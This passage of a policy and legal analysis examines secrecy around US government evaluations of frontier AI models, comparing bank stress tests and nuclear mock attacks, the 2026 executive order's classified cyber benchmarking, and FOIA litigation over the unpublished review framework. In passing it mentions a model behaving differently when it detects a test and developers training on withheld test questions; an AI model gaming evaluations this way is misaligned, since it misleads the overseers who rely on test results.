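Barr cast the only vote against the Fed's stress test reforms, saying the test would lose credibility and could no longer properly judge the largest banks' capital. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, would stop using the test to set capital and make it a flexible tool for finding weaknesses. His proposal would separate the rule that binds banks, which they need to know in advance, from the search for weaknesses, which works better when they cannot prepare. Neither side yet has evidence from a full cycle under the final rules to show how much banks will game them.

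The Fed's equations would not help anyone attack a bank, and its staff can write a new recession scenario every year. The threshold and the scoring rule are the equivalent of those equations in an AI evaluation. The Fed's decision is not a precedent for publishing an answer key about weapons, which is a different kind of secret. The banks also had a legal grievance because the test was binding on them, which is harder for a developer to claim about a voluntary review.

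### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Since 2005, American law has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stage mock attacks on nuclear power plants at least once every three years. Guards and attackers use weapons fitted with lasers instead of live ammunition. The attackers try to reach and disable a "target set", a group of equipment whose loss could seriously damage the reactor.

The NRC publicly describes the threat in general terms, as well-trained attackers who may have inside help and may use vehicles or boats. It puts their number and weapons in separate documents that it protects as "Safeguards Information", a legal category for unclassified details of nuclear security. Plant operators receive those documents because they have to build defences to match, so they know what the regulator expects of them even though the public does not.

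Operators learn about any weakness at once and must put temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave. Congress receives a yearly report on the exercises in classified and unclassified versions. The unclassified version is public and gives overall results without the details that would point an attacker to a weak plant. In 2004 the NRC stopped publishing its security findings for individual plants. It later resumed releasing cover letters indicating in general terms whether inspectors had found a problem.

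In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had written its secret description of the threat. The NRC's staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the nuclear industry objected. The investigators concluded that this made the standard appear to be based on what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against, rather than on the threat itself. They were able to publish this conclusion without naming the weapons. The public would not have learned of the problem from the exercise results, because a plant can pass a test that is too easy without cheating.

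Plant operators know weeks in advance when a mock attack will happen, partly for safety, because the plant's real guards carry loaded guns. The exercise therefore shows how well a prepared force performs, much as an AI test may show only how a model behaves when it detects a test. But a weakness in a model has wider consequences than a gap in one plant's fence, because a way around the model's safeguards works wherever people use that model.

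### Which layers each regime opened

| Layer | Airport screening | Bank stress tests, under the 2026 rules | Nuclear mock attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Public in general terms | Public in full, as a yearly scenario | Public in general terms; operators get the details |
| Standard for passing | No published pass rate for covert tests | Public | General aim public; operators get the details |
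| Test method | Agency staff and others with a need to know | Public, including the equations | Public in outline; operators see the exercise itself |
| Results | Agency and Congress; the public got failure rates from leaks | Public, bank by bank | Operators and Congress in detail; the public gets overall figures |
| Weaknesses found | Agency and Congress; the public gets broad causes | Limitations of the models public; banks' confidential data closed | Operators and Congress; the public gets general statements |

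The banks won the most openness. They had money at stake, lawyers, and a test whose details can't physically hurt anyone, advantages the public lacks in the other two cases. Airport screening is the worst model for AI, because officials withheld even the failure rate and outsiders could not tell whether the officials were protecting passengers or themselves.

The nuclear arrangement is the closest match for tests of dangerous AI abilities. It gives the White House some support for keeping precise thresholds from the public. But the NRC shares its standard with every operator that must meet it, and congressional investigators can read the secret version and publish their criticism.

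## What does the United States keep secret about its own tests?

The American testing centre has published detailed reports on Chinese AI models but far less about American ones. In September 2025, when it was still called CAISI, it found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In May 2026 it judged a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the American frontier, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.

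By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST lists only a handful of reports on particular models among the centre's publications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the centre's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. So the public already could not see most of the government's testing before the White House got involved.

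On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They were renegotiated from earlier voluntary deals and allowed testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Within a week the department removed the announcement from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page showed an error message and later redirected to CAISI's own site. Officials gave no reason. The removal hid very little because journalists had already reported the terms.

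### What the executive order makes secret

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, allows the government up to 30 days with a new model. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation. The draft he rejected in May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm.

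Section 3(a) of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. They must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", which the order does not define. Section 3(a) covers only cyber abilities, so it gives no reason to keep tests of biological or chemical knowledge secret.

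The order is unclear about who decides whether a model is covered. It gives "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, in consultation with the head of CISA and White House advisers on cyber security and science. Grammatically, the determination is the choice of threshold. But Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to include the decision on whether each model is covered, and the Office of Senator Budd (2026), in a letter, takes it to include the decision on when to share results. Section 3(b) lets a developer ask "the Federal Government" whether its model qualifies, but doesn't name an official who must answer.

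The agencies will share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which gives nobody a right to see one. Hickok presumes that participating companies will learn their own scores but suspects that staff without a security clearance may not. The order requires no report to Congress or the public.

Under the voluntary framework in section 3(b), a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help the government choose those partners. General release may come later still. Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* states that the government has no veto and developers control when they release their models.

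Nothing in section 3(b) of the order requires officials to hide the framework, so keeping it secret was the White House's choice. The section never uses the word "classified," and it mentions confidentiality and nondisclosure only as conditions on the government's access to a developer's model. WilmerHale, a law firm, advised clients to expect the criteria for covered models to be a focus of agency rulemaking, which normally happens in public.

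### The reported halt to publication

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Later that month Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The evidence for this instruction comes from the press, and the centre's later publications show that any halt was partial.

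CAISI still publishes some of its research, so ABC News goes too far in reporting that the centre has stopped. In July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The full report has 21 pages, including appendices on the benchmarks, the test setup and the statistical method. By August the centre had also published cyber results for Kimi K3, another Chinese model. A chart in NIST's account of those results shows in how many tasks each model reached each step of building a working exploit. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, joint work with UK AISI, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing.

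There is a reasonable argument for withholding some results for American models but not Chinese ones. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it, so an adversary learns nothing from a published score that it couldn't measure itself. From a cyber score for an unreleased American model, a foreign government might learn how far ahead the United States is and whether the model is worth stealing. But this argument doesn't extend to the centre's methods for testing American models, and the centre has already published its methods for testing Chinese ones. Its July assessment even compares the most capable American and Chinese models on overall ability.

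### The unpublished framework

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the framework. An official said in early August that the administration had finalised it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August officials went through the framework with technology companies in Washington. They included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, which describes the document as still a draft. But Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites a Semafor report that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from these conversations. Both accounts could be right if only a few small companies attended.

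Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that even some people who had seen the framework were unsure how it would work. Models with downloadable weights were exempt then, though officials were considering whether to include them.

Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result of a review, or even reveal that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Without the criteria or the result, outsiders cannot tell whether he was describing a hard test or an easy one.

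Meanwhile the civilian centre lost two directors. The Commerce Department hired the first in April 2026 and fired him within days. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation. The head of NIST has since been acting director. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It was renamed CAISSI after an order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains the change.

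The centre is also moving closer to the White House. In October the administration was planning to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there, to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money.

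By December the administration was putting its public effort into a different document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. Trump posted the one-page text online. It commits the companies to internal controls, outside audits and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The accord doesn't reveal how the government tests the companies' models, and the framework remains unpublished.

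### The reasons for secrecy

The White House did not respond to repeated requests for comment from CBS News, so most of its case for secrecy has reached the public second-hand. Mitchell lists two defences, national security and the fact that the document will keep changing. Reed Albergotti gives a third in his Semafor commentary, saying he thinks the government's methods are still immature.

The security argument is the best of these, and Hickok, who opposes the order, accepts that argument for the benchmark. But it doesn't extend to how a company applies for a review or which official decides.

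The argument for keeping the framework secret because it may change is weaker. An official called the framework final in August, and governments often publish documents that they expect to revise, as the Federal Reserve now does every year with its stress tests. An early version could mislead a company, but the companies at the August meeting ran the same risk.

Albergotti compares AI today with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and research. He also thinks the private sector knows more about AI safety than the government does. If he is right, the government has a lot to gain from showing its methods to people who could improve them.

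### The critics, and a position in between

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, calls the decision "baffling" and objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked Trump to publish the framework in a letter that ARI (2026) posted. They argue that a framework known only to the largest companies could help those companies entrench their models and capture the regulator. A company that knows the criteria can plan a release around them, while its rivals may have to guess. Theresa Payton, White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody really understands what will put a model "in the penalty box".

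Hickok worries about favouritism. She notes that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whose department includes the NSA, boasted online of having thrown Anthropic out of the department for good. His boast doesn't show that the NSA would treat an Anthropic model unfairly. Officials have more room for favouritism when they choose trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and the order sets no criteria for who gets it.

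Mistakes in the standard may also go uncaught. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the arrangement as one in which the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, should check the benchmark. The benchmark could stay secret during such a check, as the nuclear regulator's protected standard did when congressional investigators reviewed it.

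Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute think tank, takes a position between the two camps. "There may be good reasons to classify the benchmark," he told Mitchell, but none "to hide how the program works". The coalition similarly accepts in its letter that the government may withhold some portions for security. Chilson's distinction also matches the order, which classifies the benchmarking in section 3(a) and leaves the framework in section 3(b) unclassified.

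Under this compromise, the government would publish how a developer asks for a review, who decides and by when, what officials may do with the model, how they choose trusted partners, and how a company can contest a decision. None of this would help anyone break into a computer. The threshold is harder to publish because it is set in the classified process. If officials would not publish it, they could still share it in confidence with every developer that might need it, including small ones, as the nuclear regulator does with plant operators.

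### What Congress can demand

Senators from both parties have asked for more openness. Budd's letter of 26 June supports a role for the NSA but asks the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argues that CAISI's public reports help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and that open findings benefit the whole research community.

Five Democratic senators sent the administration a longer list of nine questions on 3 August, the day before the companies met in Washington. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly signed the letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), which followed a June export-control directive that had led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide. They ask what standards apply to restricting a model, which officials are responsible, whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking,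 and how a company can appeal. They also ask how officials record the changes that they informally press developers to make. The senators request an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, which would put Chilson's compromise into practice.

Neither letter can force an answer. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but that usually requires the support of the chair, and so of the majority party. A president who claims executive privilege can then keep the dispute in court for years. Classification need not stop members of Congress from getting an answer, because they may receive classified information without a security clearance, although their staff need one. The law also requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but officials could argue that testing a commercial AI model is not an intelligence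 activity.

The order relies on existing funding, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so Congress could also make future funding for the centre conditional on a yearly public report.

The order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), as Hickok complains, but the GAO's powers come from statute. It can examine a federal programme on its own initiative or at a committee's request, and agencies must give it records of their activities. If an agency refuses, the GAO can sue, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. The White House can also block a suit over some internal deliberations by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work. Even a suit that goes ahead can fail. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed the GAO's case for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force.

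Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each department, can usually read anything their department holds. The Commerce Department's inspector general could ask who told CAISI to stop publishing, and whether anyone has changed its findings since. The NSA's part is harder to investigate, because the defence secretary can cite national security to stop his department's inspector general from auditing intelligence matters, though Congress must be told. The Treasury and homeland security secretaries have similar powers, so the heads of all three departments that run the classified benchmarking could limit an inquiry into it.

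Congress could settle much of the dispute by writing the review into law. One pending bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment, and a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the next Congress convenes in January 2027. That Congress's committee chairs will also decide whether to issue subpoenas for answers to the senators' questions.

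## Can freedom-of-information law force disclosure?

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records and sue if the agency refuses. If the suit succeeds, officials must obey the court's order, whereas they don't have to comply with a senator's letter. FOIA will probably never force the release of the classified cyber benchmark. The outcome is less certain for the unpublished framework, which the nonprofit Protect Democracy has been trying to get since August 2026.

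FOIA covers the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), although both belong to the Executive Office of the President. It doesn't cover Congress, the courts, the president's closest staff or private organisations. A FOIA request therefore can't obtain a test report held only by OpenAI or METR.

### From request to judge

An agency normally has 20 working days to answer a request. A requester who can show urgency may ask for expedited processing, which moves the request up the queue. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can go to court, where the agency has to justify whatever it withholds.

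The requester is at a disadvantage in arguing about documents that only the agency has read. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, told agencies to list the records they were withholding. This list, called a *Vaughn index*, describes each record and names the exemption the agency relies on.

An agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. If it says that it can't, it should explain how much of the document is exempt and how that material is spread through it. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) cites a 1977 ruling, *Mead Data*, for this duty. Since 2016, to withhold material, an agency has usually also had to show that it can foresee actual harm from release.

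A judge who doubts the agency's account can read the records privately (*in camera review*). Congress extended this power to classified records in 1974, after the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not review whether records were properly classified. Judges still rarely overrule officials on national security. The D.C. Circuit gives "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn explanation and asks only whether it is "logical" or "plausible".

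### What each exemption would cover in an AI test

Five of FOIA's nine exemptions matter most here. *Exemption 1* covers properly classified information, such as the cyber scenarios and the threshold from the order's classified benchmarking.

*Exemption 3* covers information that another statute tells agencies to withhold. The NSA has had such a statute since 1959, and courts read it to cover almost anything about the agency's activities. A request for the cyber benchmark would therefore probably fail even if the benchmark were declassified. A technology-transfer law also lets federal laboratories withhold some results of cooperative research with companies, for up to five years. This law could cover the results of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre if its agreements with developers take the required form.

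Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from outside the government. A developer's internal test results or a description of its safeguards could qualify. Under *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the company must customarily and actually keep the information private, but it no longer has to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

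*Exemption 5* protects internal government documents that an agency could refuse to hand to an opponent in a lawsuit. Staff advice about where to set a threshold would fall under the *deliberative process privilege*, which exists so that officials can argue frankly before a decision. The exemption also covers lawyers' advice and communications with the president or the president's close advisers.

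*Exemption 7(E)* covers law-enforcement techniques whose release could help people evade the law. A regulator might use it to withhold its methods for catching developers who cheat on a mandatory test. The records must have a law-enforcement purpose, but agencies interpret this requirement loosely. New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Urges D.C. Court to End FBI's Stonewalling over Payments* (2026) describes how the FBI used the exemption to refuse even to confirm whether it had records of payments to social media companies. The group, which is suing the FBI, argues that the bureau can't assume every such record has a protected purpose.

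None of these exemptions fits well with a common reason for secrecy, which is to keep developers from training on the test questions. Suppose the testing centre wrote 300 unclassified chemistry questions and withheld them only for that reason. The questions didn't come from a company, a finished test isn't advice, and a standards agency doesn't enforce the law. Agencies once withheld material like this under Exemption 2, but the Supreme Court confined that exemption to personnel matters in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). The centre could argue that its tests serve a security purpose and so fall under Exemption 7(E), which courts have sometimes interpreted broadly. It is uncertain how a judge would treat a held-out AI test, but Congress could settle the question with a short statute.

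### The case against the cyber director

On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy sent the same request to ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the scheme. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. The group deliberately left out the benchmark, stating in its *Complaint* (2026) that it wants only "the unclassified procedural and contractual architecture".

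Three weeks later, no agency had produced a record or agreed to speed up its response, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Only the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had addressed the substance, saying it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. That explanation is believable, since its quarterly report (ONCD, 2026) lists 144 backlogged requests, although the office had received only 13 new ones that quarter.

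Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington and asked for an injunction. It wanted the searches done by 15 September, and the records and a Vaughn index by the end of the month. Its main argument for speed was that developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so several more would go through a review that outsiders could not examine before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

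OSTP's first release came quickly, but nearly all of its 132 pages were blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and records of the legal authority for both schemes. ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October. It withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, and said it could not reasonably separate any part for release. The fullest account of its letter, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review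 Framework* (2026) from the online news site Bot Mutiny, describes the index as follows:

| Record | Date (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index has no entry described as GOLD EAGLE participation terms, so either the agencies have no such document or their search missed it. Protect Democracy can ask the judge to examine the search. The only record the government offers on legal authority is a draft of the order, written nine days before Trump signed it. That suggests either that officials wrote no separate legal justification for the finished framework or that an office outside the lawsuit has one.

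Bot Mutiny reported on 6 November that it had found no court ruling on any of these grounds. How well each would hold up in court therefore has to be inferred from the statutes and older cases.

### Is the framework classified at all?

Exemption 1 would be the government's strongest ground if the framework were properly classified. But on 3 August a White House official implied it wasn't classified, reportedly telling Axios that things being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". By 30 October ONCD was claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

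The two statements may differ because somebody classified the document in between, because only part of it is classified, or because the official was wrong. A judge would also give an anonymous official's quotation in the press much less weight than a sworn declaration.

The 2009 executive order on classification lets an agency classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official directs the decision document by document. The order forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. It also sets three classification levels, for information whose disclosure could cause "damage", "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage". ONCD's phrase, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, matches none of these. The mismatch may be careless drafting, but a judge could reasonably want to know who classified the framework, when, and at what level.

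The companies' access to the document is a harder problem for the government. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the details would go only to companies taking part in the process. If employees without security clearances read the same seven pages, it is hard to believe the pages were classified at the time. If the readers had clearances, or saw an unclassified version, the sharing does little to weaken the government's case.

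A document can remain protected from disclosure after the government has shared it with outsiders. In *Center for International Environmental Law v. Office of the United States Trade Representative* (2013), an environmental group sought a short paper that American trade negotiators had given in confidence to more than 30 foreign governments. A district judge ordered its release, but the D.C. Circuit reversed, accepting the government's view that publication could hurt future negotiations. An AI company differs from a foreign government under a confidentiality agreement, but the case shows how far judges will defer to the government even when many outsiders have the document.

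Leaks don't help the requester much either, because courts generally treat secrecy as waived only when the government has officially released the same specific information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), for example, relied on unnamed sources when it reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art".

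### The cybersecurity law

The statute cited under Exemption 3 is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It encourages companies to tell the government about attacks by protecting the companies from some lawsuits, and it requires officials to withhold what they receive. It covers "cyber threat indicators" (information needed to identify a threat, such as a method of attack or a vulnerability) and "defensive measures" against threats.

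A seven-page framework written by officials doesn't look like either. The protected information is supposed to be what companies give the government, whereas the government gave this framework to companies. A sentence in it might repeat a vulnerability that a company had reported, but that would justify removing only that sentence. The messages to AI companies fit slightly better because they draw on information that companies supplied, though a customer's name doesn't describe an attack or a defence.

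The 2015 law's survival was also in some doubt. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and the extension then in force ran only to 30 September 2026, according to the complaint. In August the Senate passed a bill to extend it to 11 December, while the House passed one that didn't extend it. The outcome probably makes no difference for these records, because the law preserves its protections for information obtained before it expires, and every record for which ONCD cites it dates from before 30 September. But the statute seems to protect a different kind of information, which is a problem for the government.

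### Can a voluntary scheme be "working law"?

The deliberative process privilege protects the discussion before a decision but not the decision itself. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an agency can't use Exemption 5 to withhold its *working law*, the rules and interpretations it applies. Otherwise, an agency could keep the rules it applies to people secret by labeling them internal memos.

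The framework looks finished. It is dated the day before the deadline, and an official called it complete. The government could reply that it expects to revise the text, but nearly every policy can be changed later, and in *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021) the Supreme Court asked whether the agency treated the document as its final view.

A better argument for the government is that the framework is voluntary and therefore not law of any kind. But a document can be working law without formally binding anyone. In *Tax Analysts v. IRS* (1997), the D.C. Circuit ordered the IRS to release legal advice that its head office sent to field staff, even though the staff weren't strictly bound to follow it. The advice showed how the agency understood the law in practice. FOIA also requires agencies to make public the "statements of policy" they have adopted, and a policy can govern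 officials even when companies are free not to take part. Once a developer takes part, the framework presumably determines what officials may do with its model and how they choose who else gets access.

Protect Democracy goes further and calls the scheme a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Its best evidence is the June directive against Anthropic, which gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Access to Mythos 5, one of the two suspended models, returned first for trusted partners only. But the Commerce Department used its export-control powers for the directive, seven weeks before the date on the framework. The episode gives developers a good reason to cooperate with any review the government proposes, but it doesn't show that the framework itself compels them to. On balance, the working-law argument still seems stronger than the government's reply, because the rule depends on whether officials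 apply the document, not on whether companies are free to refuse.

Sharing the framework weakens the government's case more under Exemption 5 than under Exemption 1, because Exemption 5 covers only communications within or between agencies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court held that letters from Native American tribes to the department were not internal, because the tribes were arguing for their own interests. AI companies that comment on the rules for reviewing their own products are in a similar position. It is also hard to describe a text that officials wrote for those companies to follow as internal advice.

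Presidential privilege can cover final documents as well as drafts. The administration invoked it when it refused to release a memo by then Attorney General Pam Bondi on accepting a jet from Qatar, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026). A White House official said the privilege protects memos in which cabinet members advise the president. The AI framework is not obviously advice to the president. A closer comparison is *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), in which a district judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid. The directive had gone to officials well beyond the president's close advisers, and the judge objected to governing by secret law. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, but its reasoning applies naturally to the seven-page framework, which was written for AI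 companies.

The draft executive order is much less likely to be disclosed. It predates the decision. Bot Mutiny reports that the index describes it as including discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit let the Justice Department withhold an opinion from the same office about the FBI's access to telephone records, because the FBI had never adopted the opinion as its policy. Protect Democracy could ask for any factual passages, but a judge is unlikely to release the legal advice.

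### The trusted partners

The 28 messages name the organisations that the government cleared to use a model before its release. ONCD's justification is that it derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. A customer list is a standard example of confidential commercial information, so Exemption 4 is a reasonable fit. The exemption can still apply even though officials wrote the emails.

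The exemption for commercial information isn't a perfect fit. The lists may belong to the companies, but the government decides whom to clear. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that prison officials hadn't adequately justified withholding the identities of companies that supplied an execution drug. The officials had to show that the information was itself commercial, not just that publicity would hurt business. ONCD might likewise have to show what a trusted partner's name reveals about trade. The exemption would be particularly hard to apply to a partner that has announced its own access.

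National security is also a plausible reason to withhold the names. A foreign intelligence service that wants to steal an unreleased cyber model would benefit from knowing which hospitals, banks or software firms already have it, since some of them will be easier to break into than OpenAI. This argument is stronger than any the government has offered for withholding the framework, but Exemption 1 still applies only if the messages were properly classified.

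The public has a strong interest in the partners' names, because officials could use early access to reward friends. FOIA gives that interest no direct weight under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, so a judge who thinks favouritism is likely must still uphold a valid exemption claim. A FOIA request might instead produce the criteria for choosing partners, if the framework contains any.

### Separating the text from the benchmark

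ONCD's claim that it can't release any part of the framework is hard to accept. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order calls for the framework to set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure while the government has a model. Most of that could appear in an ordinary contract. The classified threshold may also be in the text, but an official could black out a number or a paragraph and release the rest.

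The classification rules require officials to mark which portions of a document are classified. If the framework carries such marks, much of the work of separating classified from unclassified text is already done. If every paragraph is marked secret, the government will have to explain why its official spoke of the framework as unclassified in August.

This makes the framework a good candidate for in camera review, in which the judge reads the document privately. Judges are more willing to do this when there are few pages and the two sides disagree about what they contain. The framework's seven pages would take less than an hour to read. The judge might still defer to officials about individual passages, but she could tell whether the document was a cyber test or a set of administrative instructions, which is the main dispute. The most likely good result for Protect Democracy is a partly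 redacted framework that shows how the scheme works but not how the government measures danger.

### How long it takes

Requesters can expect long delays. Federal agencies' FOIA requests and backlog both reached records in fiscal year 2025, with 1.7 million requests received, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. In November 2022, a researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked the Justice Department for its legal analysis of a central bank digital currency. The department refused in 2025, citing privilege, and his lawsuit was dismissed in November 2026, according to the institute's *Why Is President Trump's DOJ Protecting Biden's CBDC Plan?* (2026).

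By that standard, Protect Democracy did well to get a complete index in 12 weeks. The index gave the public the framework's title, date and length, and it committed the government to specific legal grounds that a judge can examine. But written arguments usually come next, and then perhaps an appeal. In that time, OpenAI or Anthropic could release several more models, and the White House could replace the framework, leaving Protect Democracy with an old version.

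### Britain and the European Union

The United Kingdom's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to UK AISI because the institute is part of a government department. Section 23 exempts information that came from, or relates to, listed security bodies, including MI5 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The exemption is absolute, so it applies regardless of the public interest in disclosure. UK AISI isn't on the list, but anything in its files that came from GCHQ would be exempt.

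For other sensitive material, the British law is more flexible than the American one. Section 24 covers information that must stay secret to safeguard national security, and section 43 covers trade secrets and information likely to harm commercial interests. Both require the department to weigh the public interest in disclosure. A requester could therefore win even if publishing a test result might hurt a developer, by showing that the public had more to gain from knowing it. The Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, can order release, and either side can appeal to a tribunal. Ministers have ways to resist, including issuing a certificate that section 24 applies, which is difficult to challenge.

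In the European Union, Regulation 1049/2001 gives citizens and residents a right to documents held by the European Commission, including its AI Office, which supervises the most capable models. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, even if there is a public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. As in the United States, it must release any part of a document that no exception covers.

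The EU's AI Act requires officials to keep confidential the trade secrets and source code they obtain while enforcing it. Developers would cite this duty if someone asked the AI Office to release a safety evaluation. In some fields, such as competition law, EU courts also let the Commission presume that whole investigation files are confidential without examining every document. If the courts extended that presumption to files on AI models, a requester would have to rebut it before getting even a redacted report.

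## What can a court see when the government pleads national security?

Someone who files a freedom-of-information request is asking the government to publish a document, but a party to a lawsuit can ask for more limited disclosure. A judge can issue a *protective order*, which lets only named lawyers or experts read sensitive evidence, under set conditions. A record that Exemption 1 keeps from the public could therefore still, in principle, be disclosed to the government's opponent in court. Governments often resist even that, and legal systems differ over which side should be disadvantaged when the evidence stays secret.

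### The state secrets privilege

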